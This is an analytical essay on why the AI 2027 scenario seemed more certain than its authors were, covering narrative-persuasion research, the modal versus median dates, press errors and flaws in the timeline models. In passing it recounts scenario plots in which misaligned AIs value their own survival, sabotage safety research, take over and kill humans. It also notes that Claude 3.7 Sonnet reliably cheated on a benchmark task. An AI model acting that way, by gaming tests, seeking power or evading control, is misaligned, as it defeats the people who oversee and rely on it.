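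Readers can use the frequency version to check AI forecasts by asking in how many of 100 possible futures a company automates its coding by 2027, and in how many of those China also steals the model. No one can count these futures, but the question makes it clear that some include the automation without the theft.

### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

A story also leads its readers to imagine the outcome, which can make it seem more likely even without new evidence. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining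 a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference. He concluded that people treat an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily, a habit known as the availability heuristic.

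Derek Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers a different account. To imagine or explain an event, people have to assume temporarily that it is true and see how well it explains what they know. While they do this, they interpret the evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives, so they become more confident in it. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should have the same effect. This would also explain why adding an explanation made no difference in Carroll's study, since the students had already assumed the event was true when they imagined it.

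The students in these experiments did the imagining or explaining themselves, whereas readers of *AI 2027* receive a finished story. This difference may not matter much, because Tešić and Hahn report that research has consistently found people more confident in an event after someone gives them an explanation for it. The method may also affect the writers, who spent months on a story that readers can finish in an evening. Kokotajlo's team wrote each period by assuming that everything before it had happened, which is the kind of task Koehler describes.

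Koehler's account also suggests a remedy, which is to give the same attention to a competing outcome. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* offers a competing outcome on whether humans stay in control, but not on the speed of AI progress, because readers of either ending assume throughout that AI automates AI research in 2027.

### Listing the possibilities

People also give an event a higher probability when a description lists the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If someone compares description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

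P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to raise its support. It can remind people of cases they had forgotten, or make cases they already knew about more prominent.

Suppose that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 for some reader and "no AI catastrophe" has 8. The reader's judged probability of a catastrophe is 2/10, or 20 percent. If a writer then describes several kinds of catastrophe and raises the first number to 4, the probability becomes 4/12, or 33 percent. If the writer also describes several ways to avoid a catastrophe, such as slower progress, a treaty or successful safety research, and this doubles the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 16, the probability returns to 4/20, or 20 percent.

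In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found the effect in doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to estimate the probability of different diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Some doctors saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. Others saw a longer list, which also named three of the diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered. They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31 percent on the short list to 16 percent on the long one.

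In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent. Since exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, the averages should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to 164. This result goes further than the Polish one because the researchers could compare the estimates with frequencies in the medical literature. Every group's average was higher than the actual frequency, so describing one outcome did more than correct a guess that was too low.

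The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Some medical students gave a patient a 78 percent chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave the same patient a 21 percent chance of dying there, for a total of 99 percent. Asking about an outcome doesn't by itself raise people's estimate of its probability. People overrate the possibilities a description spells out and underrate those it leaves in a general category such as "none of the above".

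Unlike these lists, which name several routes, a scenario describes one in detail. But it leaves readers with a similar imbalance, because one future has names and dates while all the others are grouped together as "something else". Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at the same level of detail. A reader of *AI 2027* could follow this advice by writing a page on how AI progress might stall before 2030. More scenarios help only if they cover a range of outcomes, since five stories about different AI takeovers would increase the imbalance.

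The effect can also change decisions. In a last experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, and that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20 percent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 percent when it also named four other conditions. Similarly, an official who reads about only one AI danger might overlook precautions against the others.

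### What full-length stories do

Research suggests that longer stories change beliefs, but only modestly. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock studied how absorbed readers become in a story, which they call transportation. Their main text was about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who felt more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story implied and noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Labeling the text as fact or fiction made little difference. Much of this evidence is correlational, so people who already held such beliefs may have found the story more absorbing.

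Readers also learn false facts from stories. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Marsh, Meade and Roediger gave people short stories that contained errors and later tested their general knowledge. The readers repeated some of the errors in their answers, and often thought they had known them before reading. This is a particular risk with a text like *AI 2027*, which mixes real trends with invented figures.

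Braddock and Dillard's (2016) meta-analysis of narrative persuasion combined experiments that measured the beliefs of about 7,400 people. The average correlation between reading or watching a story and holding the beliefs it favours was 0.17. With two groups of equal size, this means that a randomly chosen person from the story group would hold the belief more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if stories had no effect.

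This figure compares a story with no story, but critics of narrative forecasts need a comparison between a story and a plain statement of the same claims. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) reviewed experiments that compared narrative with statistical evidence, and found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Most such experiments concern health, where good statistics exist. No such statistics exist for superintelligence, so the result may not carry over, but it is still a reason to doubt that stories always persuade better than statistics.

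*AI 2027* combines a story with research supplements. The supplements might convince some readers who would resist the story, and other readers might trust the story because the supplements exist, without opening them. An experiment would have to separate the effects of the two to show how much the storytelling adds to readers' belief in the forecast.

### Experiments on AI

Young and Carpenter, in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have influenced them, but people who already worry about machines may also choose different films. The finding is also about whether people oppose these weapons, not whether they expect someone to build them.

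Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to find out whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from the harms AI already causes. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more worried about the immediate harms.

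This is good evidence that a message about AI catastrophe can influence opinion, but it comes from headlines rather than stories. Neither experiment asked people to judge a technical claim on which *AI 2027* depends, such as how much AI will speed up AI research. A reader might become more afraid of AI after reading the story and still predict the same date for a superhuman coder, much as Carroll's students became more hopeful about a football team without changing their forecast of its record.

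Researchers could test the effect of storytelling directly by giving some people *AI 2027*, others a plain list of its claims and reasons, and others an unrelated text. Everyone would then estimate the probability of a superhuman coder by a given year, and of humans losing control if one arrives. If readers of the story gave higher estimates than readers of the list, the storytelling itself would have raised them. The researchers would have to wait to see what happened before they could judge whether those estimates were also too high.

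### "It sounds like science fiction"

A story can also make a forecast less believable, because some people who hear of AIs killing almost everyone think of a film and stop listening. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) recalls asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book event why campaigners against data centres and people who fear extinction have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has called AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates what AI companies' products can do and distracts from more ordinary harms.

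Wennerberg also attributes the disbelief to safety researchers' calm, technical tone when they discuss the end of humanity. Most people would expect anyone who really believed it was coming to be terrified. One of his examples is a long, carefully worded post in which the researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI misalignment would end normal life within a year at "maybe 20%". If Wennerberg is right, charts and careful qualifications might make a forecast less convincing to the public, even though a careful reader would want them. However, an audience's laughter and a few posts are thin evidence, and Wennerberg doesn't try to judge whether the forecasts are true.

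A forecast's resemblance to fiction gives readers one reason for caution. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias". Films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, so we probably overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories and neglect the dull ones. Humanity could die out suddenly, without warning or a struggle, but that would make a dull film. Scenario writers are also tempted to favor good stories. Wennerberg complains that the AI Futures Project gives only a few short paragraphs to "Plan S", in which the world stops short of superintelligence and daily life goes on, while its preferred plan ends with a party on the eve of superintelligence. Support theory predicts that readers will underrate the duller future because it is described in less detail.

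But this bias concerns the choice of stories, so it isn't evidence that a particular one is false. In a 2007 essay on what he calls generalising from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky objects to people citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI. Screenwriters invented the events in these films to entertain audiences, so they aren't evidence of what real machines will do. For the same reason, resemblance to a film isn't evidence against a forecast, such as one in which a company's AI sabotages safety research.

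It helps to question each detail separately. *Burdensome details* describes a futurist who predicts a nanotechnology war that starts when China breaks an arms control agreement, and asks how the futurist knows it will be China. A reader can ask the same about China's theft of Agent-2's weights in *AI 2027*, and might decide that another country could steal them, or that nobody will. Neither answer settles whether AI can automate AI research, which depends on technical evidence that is the same whether or not the story resembles a film.

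## How sure were AI 2027's authors, and how sure did they sound?

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander each thought its main events would probably happen later than in the story. They kept the date because Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year. They disclosed this at the time, but mostly in a footnote, a supplement and a blog post, while the title and story gave one date.

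### What the authors believed in April 2025

In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic published three overall forecasts for that milestone, one from each of them and one from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later listed the team's April 2025 medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task.

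| Forecaster | Superhuman coder, median | 80 percent interval | AGI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | not given | not given | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2031 |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 | not given |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 | not given |

Lifland and FutureSearch each gave at least a 10 percent chance that nobody would have a superhuman coder by 2050. Dan Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, called the other forecasts excellently done, but his group expected a superhuman coder later than either Lifland or Jurkovic did. The graph at the top of the supplement also assumes no large catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns or serious supply problems, any of which could delay one.

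Kokotajlo, the lead author, had held a median of 2027 for AGI since December 2022, and he still held it when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the story's research supplement. So he already thought the story's date was probably too early when it was published.

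By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. At launch, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten, in a post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that it "would be annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether they really expected things to move this fast. He suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a 20 percent chance of moving at least that fast.

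In AI 2027's first footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their median date for AGI was somewhat later than the story's, which showed "something like our mode". On 22 November 2025 they added a paragraph to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". It says that "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and that "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", with medians "somewhat longer". Lifland put it a little more loosely to Filan, saying that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or as close to the most likely one.

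The team was also unsure about much of what happens after the coder arrives. In the story, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources and survival, for their own sake. Lifland recalls that the team gave this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and used it because they had to pick something.inThe race ending also has a misaligned AI kill all humans after taking over. Lifland puts the chance of that, given a takeover, below 50 percent, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the story.

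### The most likely year and the median year

Because delays can be much longer than time savings, an event's most likely year can fall well before its median year.

The following example is an illustration and not anyone's actual forecast. Suppose the wait for a superhuman coder, counted from the start of 2025, follows a lognormal distribution. This is a common way to model waits that can't be shorter than zero but can be very long. It has a median, here 5 years, and a spread σ (sigma), here 0.9. Its most likely value, the mode, is

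mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 5 × e^(−0.81) ≈ 2.2 years,

which falls in March 2027. The median falls at the start of 2030. To find the probability that the coder arrives before 2028, we need the chance of a wait under 3 years:

P(wait < 3) = Φ(ln(3/5) / 0.9) = Φ(−0.57) ≈ 28.5 percent,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same calculation gives the probability for every year.

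| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.7% |
| 2026 | 11.7% |
| **2027** | **13.1%** |
| 2028 | 11.7% |
| 2029 | 9.8% |
| 2030 | 8.0% |
| 2031 to 2034 | 19.9% |
| After 2034 | 22.1% |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, but its probability is only about 13 percent. The years on either side are almost as likely, so a small change in the forecaster's assumptions could make 2026 or 2028 the most likely instead. Lifland was even less certain, with an 80 percent interval that ran past 2050, while this one ends in 2040.

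In this example, the chance that the coder arrives by the modal date in March 2027 is 18 percent. The story can therefore be both an 80th percentile fast scenario, as Alexander described it, and the mode, as the footnote described it, though Alexander's description sounds much more cautious. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors later defended the choice of year, arguing that a scenario can use any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles as long as its writers are transparent about it. The date in the example falls within that range, but whether the team was transparent enough depends on what readers saw.

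### What readers saw

The title had the most influence on how sure the forecast sounded. The team used a survey to choose it. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he had written in 2021. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He now thinks only the third would have been better than *AI 2027*, and even that option came with a web address containing the year. Yudkowsky thought the title gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch.

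Lifland told Filan that the name "AI 2027" helped draw more attention to the date than the team had anticipated. The AI newsletter Transformer wrote in *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) that the name "suggested a clear takeaway", that AGI would exist by 2027 if trends continued. It then quoted Kokotajlo's later remark that the team's timelines had been longer than that when they published.

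The story's dates add to the impression of precision. *AI 2027* divides 2025 and 2026 into periods of several months, then covers 2027 month by month, even though the team had said that trends are a less reliable guide from 2027 on. The monthly chapters make sense because more happens in each month of the story once AI speeds up research, but a reader could easily take the heading "September 2027" for a more precise prediction than "Late 2025". The story is also in the present tense, without the "might" and "perhaps" that a forecaster would normally use.

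The opening of the site emphasises expertise. Kokotajlo and colleagues call AI 2027 a "research-backed AI scenario forecast" in the site's description and mention their "previous forecasting successes" near the top of the page. Further down, they write that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions have held up well and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. These qualifications are a reason to take the team's probabilities seriously, but the main story doesn't include those probabilities.

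AI 2027 shows charts and figures in a panel beside the text, which makes it look more like research than fiction. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the researcher Saffron Huang objects that a graph in one of the supplements shows a single line, even though its makers say their margins of error are very large. Jessica Dai, her interviewer, asks how anyone could draw such margins, and Huang answers that they would fill the whole plot. Huang complains that the line fixes one path in the reader's mind and that a warning about uncertainty doesn't undo this.

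AI 2027's caveats are explicit but less prominent than its main claims. The page opens with a prediction that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, then describes the scenario as the team's "best guess". The note about the mode is in a footnote to "best guess". In the boxes below, the team describes the story as "one of many possible futures" and calls predicting superhuman AI in 2027 "an impossible task". Readers had to open a supplement to find the medians for a superhuman coder.

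### How the press reported the date

*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) is a *New York Times* column about the launch, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted on 4 April 2025. It begins "The year is 2027" and quotes Kokotajlo's prediction that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His median for AGI was already 2028, so the missing caveat wasn't the journalist's fault in this case. Kokotajlo was more careful when the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for the *Times*. He interrupted his account to say that events could go faster or slower, and that his current guess was "more like 2028".

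Headlines left this out. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) contrasts two *New York Times* headlines, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" from 15 May and "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon" from the next day. In the British magazine The Week, the headline *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* combined the date of the AI breakthroughs with the deaths, which come in 2030 and in only one of the two endings.

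The confusion grew at the end of 2025, when the team released a new model with later dates. The business magazine *Inc.* said in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027 and that he and his co-authors were "going back on their predictions". In AI 2027's story, April 2027 is a month after the superhuman coder arrives and eight months before superintelligence.

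The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with a list of errors in the press coverage. It criticised *Inc.*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* for implying that the team had been confident about 2027. It also said that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old modal year with results from the new model that were closer to a median. In the lognormal example, this mistake alone would make an unchanged forecast look like a delay from 2027 to 2030. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, but only from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller shift than a comparison with the 2027 in the title suggests.

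The same four outlets also gave Kokotajlo as the source of dates based on Lifland's assumptions, although a note on the model's website identified them as Lifland's. The team has since made Kokotajlo's figures the default because he is better known. It says it wrote to every outlet about the errors, and that the only one to reply denied making any.

The team picked these articles for their mistakes, so they are a poor sample of the coverage. One report with a similar headline, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, did mention that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a longer wait. Still, several large news organisations got the forecast wrong even though the team had already added its direct clarification to the foreword in November.

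### The charge of false certainty

Marcus contrasts the story with its supplement on timelines, which he calls a "hidden but thoughtful" appendix. He thinks the appendix makes a decent case that superhuman coding could come in 2027, but not that it will, and complains that this distinction "never comes through in all the thrilleresque writing". All three medians fall after 2027, which supports his point. He also objects that invented characters vouch for the story's technical claims. In one scene, the president and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3 and agree that AGI is probably imminent, but readers don't learn how anyone built the system.

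Huang's objection is broader. She told Reboot that the team's emphasis on accuracy and credentials makes the future look inevitable, especially to people who haven't thought much about AI. She points out that the team used a footnote to say it hopes the story won't come true. She also complains that the team asks readers to trust its research and forecasting record but then says it isn't committed to this scenario, so readers can't tell which claims to evaluate.

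The AI Futures Project replies that it never claimed certainty and points out, correctly, that it emphasised its uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that some people take the story as a statement of what will happen, "but most people seem to not make that mistake". Lifland told Filan that the team wrote a second ending partly because it worried that a single one would make it seem too confident. But the second ending doesn't make the date look any less certain, because both endings share it.

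Kokotajlo's claim about most readers is an impression that neither side has tested with a survey. Lifland's account is less reassuring, since he says that some people focused on exactly 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that it didn't report its old medians or its new mode "very prominently", and that people other than journalists have had trouble following how its views changed.

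The team stated its doubts in the first footnote, so the critics are wrong if they mean that it hid them. They have a stronger case that the team gave those doubts too little emphasis. It could have put the median beside the year in the title, as Alexander nearly did in the subtitle of his post, without changing the story.

### Citrini's crisis of 2028

A more prominent disclaimer may not be enough, as a small investment research firm found in 2026. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers. In the scenario, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38 percent, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and falling prices and mass layoffs are reinforcing each other.

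The essay's disclaimer was prominent. Its subtitle, which the financial journalist Herb Greenberg reproduces in *How Dangerous Is This Market?*, calls it a "Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future". The introduction, reprinted in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it should prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely bad outcomes.

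On Monday, every stock that the essay named fell by several percent, according to Oninvest. The financial press cautiously linked the falls to the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that, perhaps for the first time, a "self-published work of fiction" had helped to push the market down. An earlier Fortune article (2026) described the volatility as "seemingly sparked" by the essay. Investors had already sold shares over AI several times in the previous year, so the essay may have set off a fall because investors were already nervous. Greenberg took the fall as a sign of how fragile share prices had become.

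The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, draws a comparison with the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. CBS occasionally reminded listeners that the programme was a drama, but by Krugman's account thousands of people panicked anyway. This fits Green and Brock's experiment, in which labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference to its effect on readers' beliefs.

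But the comparison is flawed, because people who fled their homes in 1938 must have believed that an invasion was under way, whereas an investor can have a good reason to sell without believing that a crisis will come. Suppose a share is worth $100 without the crisis and $62 with it. If the essay persuades an investor that the crisis is 5 percentage points more likely than they had thought, the share is worth $1.90 less to them. A 4 percent fall would require an increase of more than 10 points, which is a lot for a thought experiment, though a smaller increase would be enough for companies that the crisis would hit harder. Investors may therefore have taken the essay seriously, but the falls don't show that they mistook it for a prediction.

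The critics, too, mostly discussed whether the crisis was likely. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight that, according to Fortune, drew on current economic data. The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, collected other responses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay "excellent speculative fiction" but argued that prices would fall as fast as wages, so people's real wealth would rise, and that the government could limit the damage. The economist Marco Annunziata thought investors' real fear was the opposite, that AI would pay off too slowly to justify the investment. Both objections concern what would cause the crisis, and they would apply whether Citrini had called its essay a scenario or a forecast.

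## Did the models behind AI 2027 support its dates?

The models that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman coder, close to the story's date of March 2027. After critics found several errors, corrected versions gave medians of 2029 or 2030, with a roughly 30 percent chance that the coder would arrive by the end of 2027. The models therefore supported 2027 as a serious possibility, but this support depended much more on the forecasters' judgement than a reader would guess from the graphs and code.

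The story's date came from Kokotajlo's earlier median, not from a finished model. He based that median partly on arguments about training AIs to act as agents and partly on a crude early version of one of the models. The team then worked on the story and the supplements at the same time, and would have rewritten the story if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland estimates that the timelines model received about 5 percent as much effort as the story. He says almost none of the people who reviewed later drafts of the story looked at the model.

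### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two methods extends the trend in time horizons until AIs can do tasks as long as those a superhuman coder must handle. It starts in early 2025 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 percent interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

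Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the time horizon the trend must reach for AI to be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months, while Lifland estimated 10 years on tasks like METR's. At 2,000 working hours a year, these are about 250 and 20,000 hours. Lifland's threshold is so high because he allowed for the difference between METR's tests and real work. For real tasks, timed against the best humans, he estimated six months.

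Each forecaster also divided the probability among three shapes for the trend. Lifland gave 45 percent to a constant doubling time, 45 percent to doublings that get quicker (a "superexponential" trend), and 10 percent to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10. They then added about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than those they have released. A program repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges, and counts how often the coder arrives in each year.

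### A curve that reaches infinity

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the time the first doubling takes, and α the reduction, here 0.1. The second doubling takes T₀(1 − α), the third T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for *n* gives the number of doublings after time *t*:

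n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

Since *n* doublings multiply the horizon by 2ⁿ, the horizon at time *t* is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The part in brackets shrinks to zero as *t* approaches T₀/α, which is 45 months. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value.

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
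|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 161 hours | about 14 million hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

On this curve, the choice between the two forecasters' thresholds changes the date by only eight months. The horizon passes Jurkovic's 250 hours after 29 months and Lifland's 20,000 hours after 37. With a constant doubling time, it would pass them after 45 and 73 months, a gap of 28 months.

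The starting point also has little effect. In a June 2025 critique of the timeline models, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reported that a Reddit user had changed the initial horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The program still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, and a median of 2035. By the formula above, the extra doublings delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months, compared with more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant.

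Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the test had exposed a problem, since nobody would give a superhuman coder a 5.8 percent chance of arriving in 2025 if AIs could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. They argued that doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, so a much weaker AI belongs further back on the same curve, where doublings are slow. This is a good answer, because running the formula backwards from 15 minutes shows that a curve starting at 15 nanoseconds would take about 160 years to get there. The test shows that a user can't safely change one setting alone, but it doesn't show that the forecast from 15 minutes was wrong.

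titotal's objection to α is harder to answer. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed it at 10 percent in every run and didn't explain why. After 36 months, a reduction of 5 percent per doubling would give a horizon of about 250 hours, compared with 9,900 hours at 10 percent. At 15 percent, the horizon would already have been infinite for six months. However, when Lifland let α vary in an update dated 7 May 2025, the median moved by only one month, presumably because the slower and faster curves roughly balanced each other. Fixing α made the forecast look more certain than it should have, but had little effect on its central date.

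### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland puts more weight on the other method, which he and Jurkovic call benchmarks and gaps. It estimates when AIs will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, and then how much longer it will be before they can handle real work at an AI company.

Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the benchmark's seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. They took 1.5 as the level of the best humans. To estimate when AI would reach that level, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. With an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

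An AI at that level would still have several gaps to cross. This table gives the forecasters' median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working with very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
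| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The sums are only a guide, because the possibility of long delays makes the median of a total higher than the sum of the medians. But they show why people using the same method reached different dates. Lifland's median from this model was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was January 2032. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch calls the method clever and prefers it to intuition alone, because it uses data and breaks the question into parts. FutureSearch gave the lowest estimate for month-long tasks, where METR's trend offers some guidance, but its later date comes largely from the other six gaps. These add up to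 62 months for FutureSearch, 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic. Apart from the cost and speed gap, they are the gaps for which the forecasters had the least data.

In one row, the precise figure for the vague-instructions gap is based on three guesses by Lifland. He guessed that removing the benchmark's automatic scoring would set AIs back 1 to 18 months, that this was 5 to 50 percent of the way to really vague tasks, and that AIs would have solved 50 to 90 percent of the problem while crossing earlier gaps. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, writing, "this seems roughly right so I’ll go with that".

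titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used the logistic curve. It used date ranges that the forecasters typed in, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The fitted curve had given early 2026 to early 2027. titotal first wrote that the supplement left out the forecasters' ranges and called the omission a falsehood, then found them in one of its tables and apologised. titotal still thought the text gave the impression that the curve was used in the forecast.

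titotal also objected to the assumed ceiling. With the ceiling left free, the best-fitting curve showed AI scores almost at their maximum already. Lifland replied that this couldn't be right, because it put the ceiling at about 0.5 when reference solutions score 1.0. titotal didn't believe it either, and was arguing that the data couldn't reveal the ceiling. Lifland and Kokotajlo later agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose and dropped it. It was left over from a version of the model that predated METR's work on time horizons.

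### The error worth nine months

Both methods assume that AI will speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. In Lifland's median case, the multiplier on algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with the coder. The program raised it by equal proportions along the way, so halfway there it was

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^½ ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which AI adds to human progress. That gives

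1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^½ ≈ 1.87.

Since the multiplier applies to only half of AI progress, overall progress in the model was about 2.0 times the 2024 pace at the halfway point, but should have been about 1.4 times.

titotal found the symptom by running the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30 percent. It even produced multipliers below 1 for past years, as if early AI tools had slowed research down. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced this to the bug and found that correcting it alone moved the time-horizon median nine months later.

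After the correction, the superexponential curve also fitted earlier AI systems much better, and the curve with a constant doubling time fitted the earliest systems worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. The fit is therefore weak evidence that they had chosen the right curve.

### Six curves through the same data

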